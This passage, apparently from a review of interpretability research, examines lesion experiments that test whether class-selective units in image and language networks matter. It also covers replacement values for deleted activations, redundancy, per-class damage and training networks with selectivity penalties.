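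The team measured selectivity for classes and cautions that the results might not extend to selectivity for features. The distinction matters most in early layers, where units respond to features such as edges that appear in images of every class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) report in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that Ukita found that deleting strongly orientation-selective units from early layers did more damage than deleting unselective ones. Feature-selective units in these layers might therefore be more important than unselective ones, even though class selectivity predicts lower importance there.

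### Choosing the replacement value

Morcos and colleagues lesioned a unit by replacing its activation with a constant, which removes all the information the unit carries about the current image. They compared two constants, zero and the unit's mean activation over the training images, in cumulative lesions on CIFAR-10. The mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero in their other experiments.

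This may be because a ReLU unit often outputs zero, which would make zero a less disruptive replacement than the mean, even though the mean sounds more neutral. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the last one. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Setting the unit to zero changes its output on only one of the ten images, while setting it to the mean changes its output on all of them.

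Amjad and colleagues found that setting units to zero did not always do less damage than setting them to their mean in fully connected networks. Zero did less damage in ReLU networks trained with dropout, but in other cases the mean was better, depending on the layer, the training method and the order in which they deleted the units. They also note that setting a unit to any constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the next layer's biases, the fixed numbers that its units add to their weighted sums. If the constant is a and the weight to a unit in the next layer is w, that unit's bias changes by w × a, so a constant of zero leaves the bias unchanged.

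In some language models, replacing an activation with zero does far more damage than replacing it with its mean. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a handful of enormous activations in LLaMA2-7B. The largest varied little from text to text and averaged about 2,557, while the median activation was about 0.2. Setting four of these enormous activations to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these values being large, but they carry almost no information about the text.

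A milder version of this problem could affect the comparison with selectivity. A unit with an activation of 5 on every image has a selectivity of 0 and carries no information about the class, yet setting it to zero would change the input to the next layer on every image. Lesions to zero could therefore exaggerate the importance of some unselective units and lower the correlation between selectivity and importance. But in the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing activations with their mean did no less damage than setting them to zero, which suggests that these networks did not contain many such units.

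Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a lesion can do damage. Deletion removes the information that the component provided, and only this damage measures the component's importance. Spoofing gives the rest of the network misleading information, because the replacement value either suggests a different input or produces a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

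Replacing a unit's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average reduces spoofing. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from the constants it draws. Any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing. By this standard, Morcos and colleagues were right to prefer zero to the mean in their CIFAR-10 networks, although some other constant might have been even better.

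The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured damage. Li and Janson lesioned parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it identified which of two people in a sentence had received something. These parts were much bigger than single neurons. For the median part, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling, which uses the part's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

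The main options are as follows:

| Replacement | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | May lie far outside the unit's normal range |
| Mean | Average activation over a dataset | May be a value that the unit rarely takes |
| Resampled | Activation on a random other input | Can insert misleading information about that input |
| Contrasting input | Activation on an input that differs in one chosen respect | Tests only that difference, and someone has to design the inputs |
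| Optimal | Constant that does the least damage | Requires a separate search for each unit or group |

There is still no consensus on which replacement activations to use. For language models, recent advice favours activations from a contrasting input. For example, to find where a model stores the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, replace activations on a sentence about the Colosseum with activations on the same sentence about the Louvre. This changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question the same. It also tends to keep the network closer to its normal activations than using zero or the mean. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean only slightly more principled than zero.

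When there is no natural contrast, resampling replaces a component's activation with a value the component really takes, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it as probably the most principled of the usual methods. However, a real activation can still be misleading if it comes from a different input, and resampling did more damage than replacing with the mean in Li and Janson's test.

Researchers still delete units by setting them to zero, sometimes with extra checks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set groups of components in language models to zero, then repeated the deletions with means instead and reached the same conclusions. They also deleted random groups of the same size and type, because removing any large group is likely to do some harm. For ReLU units in an image classifier, zero is a normal output, so it is a reasonable default if the results survive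 checks like these.

Matching the number of components may not be enough, because some parts of a network are sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of whole blocks in image classifiers with its mean. For comparison, they made a change of exactly the same size in the same place, but shuffled it across channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled change reduced accuracy almost as much as the real lesion. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, the real lesion reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change. Most of the small damage in MambaVision therefore seems to come from the location and size of the change rather than from the loss of what the block had computed.

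### Redundancy and ordered lesions

Even with a better replacement value, deleting a unit can hide its importance if another unit can take over. In the toy network, deleting either of two identical cat units had no effect, although the network needed at least one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, which stays on as long as either input is on. Some language models have backup components that become active only when the main ones fail.

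*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Deleting the unit's contribution had almost no effect on the model's predictions, which on its own would have suggested that the distinction was irrelevant. But other units carried the same distinction, and removing the whole direction for it from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

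Amjad and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with cumulative lesions, but ordered the deletions by the units' properties. If selective units matter, deleting the most selective ones first should do more damage than deleting units at random, and deleting the least selective ones first should do less. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (images of clothing), with at least 35 random starts for each configuration.

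For each unit, they recorded only whether it was on or off and computed two main scores. One was its mutual information with the class. The other, a measure of selectivity, asks how far the unit's behaviour on one class differs from its behaviour on all images:

KL selectivity = max over classes y of D(P(T | y) ‖ P(T))

Here T is the unit's state, on or off, P(T) is how often each state occurs over all images, and P(T | y) is how often it occurs for class y. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit that is on for exactly one class has a KL selectivity of log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits but only 0.47 bits of mutual information. A unit that is on for exactly five classes scores 1 bit on both, so the two measures rank these units in opposite orders.

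When the team ranked all the units in the network together, their results resembled those of Morcos and colleagues. On MNIST, deleting the units with the least mutual information harmed performance more than deleting units at random, and much more in networks trained with dropout. This happened because first-layer units had less mutual information than second-layer units, so the procedure deleted most of the first layer and left the second with little input.

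Ranking the units within each layer gave a different result. In the ReLU networks, deleting units with high mutual information or high KL selectivity generally did more damage than random deletion, and deleting those with low scores did less. Exceptions included the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, where deleting the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than random deletion. The relationship was weak or unclear in networks with batch normalization and in those with sigmoid activation functions, which keep each unit's output between 0 and 1. Leavitt and Morcos later summarized the results as suggesting that selectivity is "mildly beneficial".

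Inactive units may account for part of this benefit. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 units were active. Deleting those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while deleting all the others had a negligible effect. An inactive unit has a selectivity of zero and causes no damage when deleted, so any layer with many inactive units will show a positive relationship between selectivity and damage. That relationship is little evidence that, among active units, the more selective ones matter more.

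Redundancy can hide a unit's importance, as it does in the fourth hidden layer. The network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the layer's highest-scoring units were deleted, but 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Deleting any one of them would probably have had almost no effect.

Amjad and colleagues attribute their apparent conflict with the earlier study to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. For example, two first-layer units might have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause 5 and 6 points of damage when deleted, while two second-layer units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 and cause 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit causes more damage, but across all four units, higher selectivity tends to go with less damage.

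This explains the pattern in their own networks and might explain the weak correlation that Morcos and colleagues found on MNIST. It cannot fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked within layers and found no positive relationship. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, which also made the relationship unclear for Amjad and colleagues. But the negative correlations in VGG-19 were also within single layers, and the standard version of that network has no batch normalization. Both studies with negative results deleted units one at a time, so redundancy among selective units remains a plausible part of the explanation.

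Ordered lesions can also miss important units, because they still score each unit separately. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that are each on for half of the images in both of two classes. Neither unit alone helps identify the class, but the two together identify it perfectly if an image belongs to the first class whenever exactly one of them is on and to the second class otherwise. Both units would be at the bottom of the ranking, so a researcher who deleted the lowest-scoring units first would remove them before units that the network could do without.

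## Counting the damage class by class

Morcos and colleagues scored each lesion by its effect on all classes together, which can hide a large loss in one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each class separately. They also recorded each unit's selectivity, its IoU with labelled concepts and the natural examples that activated it most. They found that a unit with almost no effect on overall accuracy could still be crucial to a few classes.

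### The bed unit

The team trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on the 365 scene classes of Places and the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. To delete a unit, they set its weights and bias to zero, which fixes its activation at zero. They then measured how many percentage points of accuracy each class lost on images held back from training. Every class has the same number of these images, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops.

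One unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responds to beds, judging by the scene photographs that activate it most. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. These figures are consistent, because an average loss of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, of which youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38.

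Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, deleting a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

For more than half of the units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, deleting that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Yet no single deletion in that layer lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, which agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found.

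### Chance and the worst class

Zhou and colleagues summarize each unit by its largest class drop. This number is biased upward because it is the largest of 365 estimates, each based on a limited number of images. Even if a lesion harmed no class in particular, one class would look worst by chance.

The paper reports 200 test images per class for Places and 50 for ImageNet, so one image is worth 0.5 points in Places and 2 points in ImageNet. (For Places, Bau and colleagues give 100 images per class, which would make one image worth a full point.)

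By a rough calculation, the bias could be several percentage points. Suppose a lesion changes the outcome for 2% of images, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, without favouring any class. With 200 images per class, an average class would have 4 changed outcomes, and its net loss would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 images, or 1 point. The worst of 365 classes would lose about 3 points by chance. On ImageNet, which has more classes and fewer images of each, the worst class would lose about 8 points.

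Chance alone could produce a typical worst-class loss of 10 points in Places only if a lesion changed the outcome for more than a fifth of all images, or about an eighth if there are only 100 images per class. That seems implausible for one unit out of 256. Chance cannot explain the 50-point loss for waterfalls. The bias is a bigger problem for the ImageNet results and for losses of only a few points.

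The team also deleted random directions as a control, which has the same bias. They rotated a layer's axes at random, as in the Network Dissection test, then set one of the new coordinates to zero and reversed the rotation. Deleting units did more damage to the worst-hit class than deleting random directions, both in AlexNet and in the last group of layers in ResNet-18. For overall accuracy, the difference was so small that the team magnified the plot's scale 1,000 times to show it.

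A rotation preserves the layer's total squared activation, so zeroing a random direction removes as much squared activation, on average, as zeroing a unit. But some units are much more active than others, and deleting a very active unit may change more answers, so chance alone could produce a larger figure for that unit. The control shows that units as a group are more specialized than random directions, but it doesn't correct the figure for any particular unit. The share of units above 10 points is probably still somewhat too high.

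A cleaner test would pick the worst-hit class on one set of images and measure its loss on another. Bau and colleagues came close to this in their ski resort experiment. They fixed the class in advance and measured the damage on separate images, so selecting the worst result cannot explain the loss they found.

Adversarial attacks, which change an image almost invisibly to make a network misclassify it, also supported the lesion results. An attack that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that lesions had identified as important for the original class or the false one. The attacks did not use the lesion results, so they provide a largely separate check on those results.

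### Which units do the most damage

Zhou and colleagues compared the damage from each lesion with four attributes of the unit. Three were its class selectivity, its highest IoU with any concept and the summed size of its weights (the L1 norm). The fourth, class correlation, measures how closely the unit's activation follows the probability that the network assigns to a class. The signs of the correlations in the paper are easy to misread, because a negative correlation there means that units with a higher value do more damage. In words, the results for AlexNet trained on Places were as follows:

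| Attribute | Effect of deleting units with higher values on overall accuracy | Effect on the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | More damage | More damage |
| Class selectivity | Less damage | More damage |
| Class correlation | Less damage | More damage |
| Highest IoU | Less damage | More damage, but a weaker relationship |

The two results for selectivity are compatible. Suppose that deleting a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and doesn't affect the others, while deleting an unselective unit lowers accuracy on 100 classes by 1 point each. Deleting the selective unit does 20 times as much damage to the class it affects most, but it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.27 for the unselective unit.

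*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later confirmed the overall result for larger lesions. Deleting channels from a trained ResNet-50 in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective, reduced overall accuracy less than deleting them in random order.

Selectivity seems to predict a unit's importance to individual classes less well than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they call it a good predictor. Barrett and colleagues, who include Morcos, put the correlation between selectivity and worst-class damage at about −0.22. They describe it as significant but relatively weak, since some highly selective units were critical for one class and many others were unimportant. That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because noise in the worst-class scores weakens the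 measured correlation.

The weaker result for IoU may reflect how general the concepts are. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes. A tree detector, for example, could help with parks, forests and ski resorts without being essential to any of them. Bau and colleagues later found that the units that matched concepts best were important to many classes, which fits this explanation.

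### Predicting which class suffers most

The team also tested whether a unit's attributes predict which class its deletion will harm most. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starts, then trained a simple classifier on units from the last convolutional layer of three copies. The classifier took all of a unit's scores on one attribute, such as its selectivity for each of the 365 classes, and predicted the most damaged class. They tested it on the other two copies.

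The classifier was right for 38.67% of units when it used IoU scores, 38.28% when it used class correlation and 38.08% when it used selectivity. Picking a class at random would be right 0.27% of the time. Always guessing the class that lesions harm most often would be a fairer baseline, but the paper does not report it.

Two layers of 256 units make 512 test cases. IoU was correct for 198 of them and selectivity for 195, a difference too small to show that either attribute is better. Combining all three attributes raised accuracy only to 39.06%, or 200 units, so they seem to contain much the same information about which class a lesion will damage.

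The near-tie supports Network Dissection. Most of its concepts are not scenes, but the classifier could still learn that units for beds matter for youth hostels and apply this to networks it had not seen. This is stronger evidence than finding a plausible label for a unit after a lesion has shown that it matters. However, some of the concepts are scenes, which may account for part of the success.

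The classifier was still wrong for more than 60% of units. Some of these errors must come from noise. If two classes lose 12 and 11 points, one or two images can change which class counts as the most damaged.

The class most damaged by deleting a unit is not always the one the unit responds to most, because the damage also depends on how close the network already was to a mistake. Suppose the bed unit adds 3 to the "bedroom" score on images of bedrooms and 2 to the "youth hostel" score on images of youth hostels. If "bedroom" leads its closest rival by 10 to 5, it still wins by 7 to 5 without the unit. But if "youth hostel" leads by only 6 to 5, its score drops to 4 and the rival wins. Deleting the unit then causes errors only on youth hostels, even though the unit contributes more to recognizing bedrooms.

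A lesion can also improve accuracy for some classes, for instance by removing evidence for a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found slight gains for a few classes, but these classes had no meaningful connection to the deleted unit. Chance could explain many of these gains, since the largest gain among 365 noisy changes tends to be overstated, just as the largest loss is. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports classes that improved while overall performance fell, and *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that deleting certain units improved accuracy on one class. Bau and colleagues found that removing the units that mattered least for a class could raise accuracy on that class. Chance is a less likely explanation for their result, because they tested on separate images.

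### Deleting groups of units

Redundancy is still a problem when damage is measured by class. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, deleting a single unit there did much less damage to the class it hurt most. Fewer units in that layer matched a labelled concept, and lesions in the layer below did more damage. Batch normalization also reduced the damage to the worst-hit class. A small loss may therefore mean that the network has spread the information across units, not that the class doesn't need it.

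To find groups of units that a class depends on, the team used a greedy search that repeatedly deleted the unit whose removal most lowered that class's accuracy. Averaged over all classes, deleting 5 units this way lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and deleting 10 lowered it by more than 40, from 50.6% to about 10% or less. Deleting randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. The greedy search favours units whose removal happens to cause damage on the images it uses, and the paper does not mention measuring the damage on separate images. The random groups were not chosen this way, so their figures do not have this bias.

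Groups can matter more than their members' individual scores suggest. According to *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), other researchers found that deleting two units together often did more damage than the two separate deletions combined. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) accounts for such interactions by averaging a unit's contribution over many combinations of other units. If each of two units can compensate for the loss of the other, its contribution is counted in the combinations where the other is missing. Deleting the 30 filters with the highest scores effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet.

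Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, instead grouped units by selectivity and average activation. For each class and layer, they divided the units into four equal sets by selectivity, defined as the difference between a unit's mean activation for the class and its mean for other classes. They then divided each set into four by average activation, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They set one group at a time to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

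Deleting the group with the highest selectivity and activation did the most damage in all four networks, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. Few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. The damage varied by class and layer. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, deleting the most selective and active group lowered the bookcase class by almost 300 places on average, while no lesion lowered the junco class, a kind of bird, by more than 60. The team tested 50 classes in AlexNet but only eight in each of the other networks.

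Average activation adds information because the usual selectivity index ignores scale. A unit with a mean activation of 0.02 for the class that activates it most and 0.01 for the others has an index of 1/3, and so does a unit with means of 20 and 10. Setting the second unit to zero removes 1,000 times as much activity. Hayne and colleagues argue that selectivity alone looked like a weak predictor in earlier studies because it grouped units with strong effects together with units with weak ones.

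The experiment doesn't fully separate selectivity from activity. A barely active unit cannot have a large difference between its mean activations, so the most selective set probably contains many of the most active units. Much of the most damaging group's effect may therefore come from activity alone. The average fall in the correct class's rank also differs from the loss of accuracy. A fall from 300th to 600th counts 300 times as much in the average as a fall from first to second, but only the fall from first to second makes a correct answer wrong.

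Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a class from the activations of one group of units. The probes did well on units strongly selective for the class, but also on units strongly selective for other classes. Deleting the second kind had no effect on the network's ability to recognize the class, but this may not show that the network makes no use of them. If a unit is normally inactive on images of the class, setting it to zero changes little on those images. Forcing such units to be active would better test whether their inactivity helps the network recognize the class.

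### Class and task lesions in newer models

Researchers have since used similar lesions in models of sound and language. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes an audio model in which 26 neurons were specific to both classical music and jazz. Setting them to zero affected those two genres more than deleting random neurons did. Accuracy improved on country and pop, possibly because the neurons had contributed to mistakes on them.

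*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compared three ways of choosing 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, to deactivate in a language model. Deactivating the neurons whose impact scores differed most between examples from a benchmark and random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Deactivating those with the highest average impact, or neurons chosen at random, had almost no effect. This does not necessarily contradict the role that Hayne and colleagues give to average activation, because an impact score is not an activation, and they found that activation mattered mainly in combination with selectivity.

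Li and Subramani deleted groups of neurons, each chosen for a particular task, and compared the damage to that task with the damage to other tasks. For groups chosen by one common method, the gap was 29.4 percentage points when they replaced activations with zero and 36.1 when they replaced them with the mean. The replacement value can therefore affect how important and how specialized a group appears.

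*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) found a particularly sharp difference between categories in a model that handles images, sound and text. The model was trained to place units with similar responses close together on a simulated sheet, as in the cortex. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision component reduced face identification almost to zero but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing units selective for those other categories had only a modest effect on faces. Conversely, pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards their typical response to faces made the model report a face for nearly every input.

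AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that these units are both necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive faces. The claim of necessity is the weaker one because of how they lesioned the units. They subtracted the difference between each unit's average response to faces and to other categories, instead of setting the unit to zero. If a unit averages 5 for faces and 1 for everything else, subtracting 4 makes its response to a typical face look like a response to something else. The rest of the network receives misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A lesion that only removed information might do less damage.

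## Training networks to have less or more selectivity

The weak and negative correlations in earlier lesion studies raised the possibility that selectivity was useless or even harmful. But lesions cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because different training might have produced an equally accurate network without them. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective units by changing how they were trained.

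### A penalty or reward for selectivity

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

The mean selectivity averages the class selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't count more than narrow ones. It excludes the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. Training can raise or lower the index because it is differentiable, meaning the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the index.

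A negative α turns the extra term into a penalty, so training lowers selectivity. A positive α rewards selectivity, and an α of zero gives ordinary training. Suppose α is −1, the mean selectivity is 0.35, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. The cross-entropy is −ln(0.5) = 0.69 and the penalty is 0.35, so the total loss is 1.04. Lowering the selectivity to 0.22 would reduce the loss by 0.13, about as much as raising the probability of the correct class to 0.57.

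### Accuracy with less selectivity

The team trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and two other networks on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies with each setting, from different random starts. Reducing selectivity had these effects:

| Network | Mean selectivity in ordinary training | Reduced to | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
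| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

Penalizing selectivity during training raised ResNet18's accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Part of this gain could have little to do with selectivity, because many kinds of training penalty help a network generalize. But rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, so it matters whether training reduces or increases selectivity.

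The average selectivity can be low even when a few units are highly selective. With a mean index of 0.12, up to 24% of units could have an index of 0.5 or more, compared with about 2% for a mean of 0.01 (counting each layer equally). The ResNet20 result near zero is therefore the best evidence that a network can work with almost no class-selective units, although that network lost about two points of accuracy.

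Class selectivity was least necessary in early layers. Penalizing it in only the first three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy and hardly changed ResNet20's. Penalizing it in only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's.

### Accuracy with more selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested, 0.1. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at an α of 5.

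Dead units, which output zero for every image and can no longer learn, could have been part of the problem in ResNet20. The team therefore replaced the ReLU with a "leaky" version that lets such units recover. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. Accuracy also fell while most units were still active. At an α of 0.7, it had already dropped by 5%, but most units still responded to more than 80% of the images.

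A shortage of channels might explain some of the lost accuracy. The early layers of ResNet18 have only 64 channels, so if each responded to a single class, they could cover at most 64 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

### Checking that the selectivity had not moved

A network could lower a unit's selectivity index without losing information about the classes. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 10 for cats and 0 for every other class, which gives an index of 1. If its activation rises by 90 on every image, the index falls to (100 − 90)/(100 + 90) = 0.05, but the next layer can undo the change by adjusting its biases.

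A second measure, precision, helps to rule this out. It is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change which images these are, so it doesn't change precision. Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty lowered precision too.

The penalty could also have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as rotating a layer's axes would. To check this, the team used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. Networks trained from different random starts always differ somewhat, so the team used the distance between pairs of penalized networks as a baseline. If the penalty merely rotated the activations, penalized networks should be about as far from ordinary ones as from each other. They were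 further from ordinary ones at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but the remaining difference might not be a loss of selectivity. The team therefore also searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that made the axes most selective, and measured that selectivity on separate images. They could recover less selectivity this way as the penalty grew, so the penalty had also reduced selectivity in combinations of units.

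However, the recovered selectivity was always higher than that of the individual units, and the penalty barely changed the recovered selectivity in the last two convolutional layers. This makes sense near the output because the class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so an accurate network must have some directions there that separate the classes. The experiment shows that individual units don't need to be selective, but a network may still need class information in combinations of units.

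### Selectivity in early training

It is puzzling that networks learn class-selective units if they don't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Leavitt, Morcos and their coauthors looked for an explanation in the first few epochs (passes through the training images). They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured selectivity in its four successive groups of layers.

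Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. It dropped over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high, at around 0.7, in the last. The team also deleted channels at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did more damage in the early epochs than later, but never as much as deleting channels at random. It did more damage than random deletion only in the last group.

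To test whether the early rise matters, the team applied a strong penalty, with an α of −20, to the first three groups at different times:

| Timing of the penalty | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start, for all 60 epochs | Lower throughout |
| From the start, removed after four epochs | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |
| Starting after one to five epochs | Almost the same |

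The paper concludes that selectivity is critical in early training, especially in the first epoch, and that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from that period. "Critical" is too strong, since the second row of the table shows that a network can miss the early rise in selectivity and still catch up. A weaker penalty, with an α of −1, made little difference even when applied from the start. But the timing clearly matters, because a strong penalty for most of training does little harm if the first epoch is free of it, so early selectivity seems to help the network reach a solution that no longer depends on it.

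Leavitt and Morcos had found that penalties much weaker than −20 could cause serious harm. Timing may explain part of the difference, but their main experiments also penalized the last layers, which the later study did not penalize.

The later study suggests, as speculation, that early selectivity provides a crude shortcut. In the first epochs, the activations of early and late layers are unusually similar, so late layers may pass on class information from early ones. But rewarding further selectivity in these epochs also reduced accuracy.

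### What a retrained network can show

In a blog post about the 2020 experiments, Meta AI (2020) asked whether class selectivity helps a network function or is only a by-product, like a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. Meta AI argued that if networks without cat neurons can recognize cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on them.

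A network trained with a selectivity penalty shows that another solution exists, but it doesn't show what the selective units do in a normally trained network. For example, the unit for beds that Zhou and colleagues deleted could still be crucial for recognizing youth hostels in their network, even if another network could recognize them without such a unit.

Lesions in networks trained without a selectivity penalty support this reply. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* studied a model that learned from images without category labels. Removing its face-selective units impaired recognition more for the kinds of images they responded to more strongly (a correlation of −0.61). Silencing face-selective units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to other categories. Later layers therefore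 depended on the selective units in earlier ones.

These experiments deleted groups of units and measured particular deficits, so they don't conflict with the finding that a network can be accurate with little selectivity. Cat neurons can still be useful in the networks that have them, but an accurate network may not have any, and a network without them may be no worse at recognizing cats.

*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* found that eight models trained without class labels still developed category-selective units. In an untrained ResNet-50, some units appeared selective for faces or scenes, but this selectivity did not carry over to new images. Training therefore produced the reliable selectivity, although this doesn't show that the models needed it.

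Whether selectivity is useful also depends on what the network has to do. Meta AI reports that networks with less selectivity were more robust to blur and noise, but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them. Such differences may not show up in ordinary test accuracy.

Ordinary test accuracy can also miss differences in how well a network handles unfamiliar combinations, such as a known car model seen from an angle that never appeared with that model in training. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) links success on these combinations to neurons that are selective for the category and invariant to the viewpoint. For example, a neuron that responds to a Ford Thunderbird from every angle would help a network recognize the car from a new angle. The paper scores each neuron by the geometric mean of its selectivity and invariance,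 so a neuron needs both to score well. If this account is right, penalizing selectivity could harm performance on new combinations even if ordinary test accuracy doesn't change.

### Class selectivity and feature selectivity

Class selectivity is only one kind of selectivity. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for vertical edges and 0 for horizontal ones, and images of every class contain equal numbers of both. Its mean activation is 5 for every class, so its class selectivity is 0 and the penalty would not change the unit, even though it distinguishes the two orientations perfectly.

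In 2018, Jumpei Ukita found that lesioning orientation-selective units did more damage than lesioning less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos report that he also found that networks whose units were more selective for orientation generalized better. They accept his study as evidence that some types of selectivity matter, but point out that an edge's orientation is a far less abstract property than an object's class.

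Ukita's results don't contradict theirs, since a network could have many edge detectors but little class selectivity. He also made his deletions after training, so they don't show that a network has to learn orientation-selective units.

The distinction is less clear for features that occur mainly in some classes. Suppose a fur detector has a mean activation of 10 for 50 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and 0 for the rest. Leaving out one of those 50, the remaining 199 classes average (49 × 10)/199 ≈ 2.5, so the detector's class selectivity is about (10 − 2.5)/(10 + 2.5) = 0.6. A strong penalty on class selectivity would therefore also discourage clean fur detectors, so the experiments are relevant to many of the object and part detectors found with Network Dissection, though not to detectors for edges or other features that all classes share.

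Cooper and colleagues (2025) also connect shared features with generalization in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They studied networks that had seen some objects in many orientations and others in only a few. They propose that neurons tuned to features common to both groups of objects allow the network to recognize the less familiar objects in new orientations, and present supporting data. Such neurons could well have low class selectivity. Generalization improved as the number of familiar objects grew, but only for orientations that were two-dimensional rotations of familiar ones.

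### Falsifiable claims about neurons

Leavitt and Morcos drew a wider lesson from these experiments in their position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, arguing that researchers too often treat an intuitive account of a network as correct without testing it. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Other researchers had replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that several methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked sensible partly because they emphasized edges, which people also find salient, and not because they revealed how the network worked.

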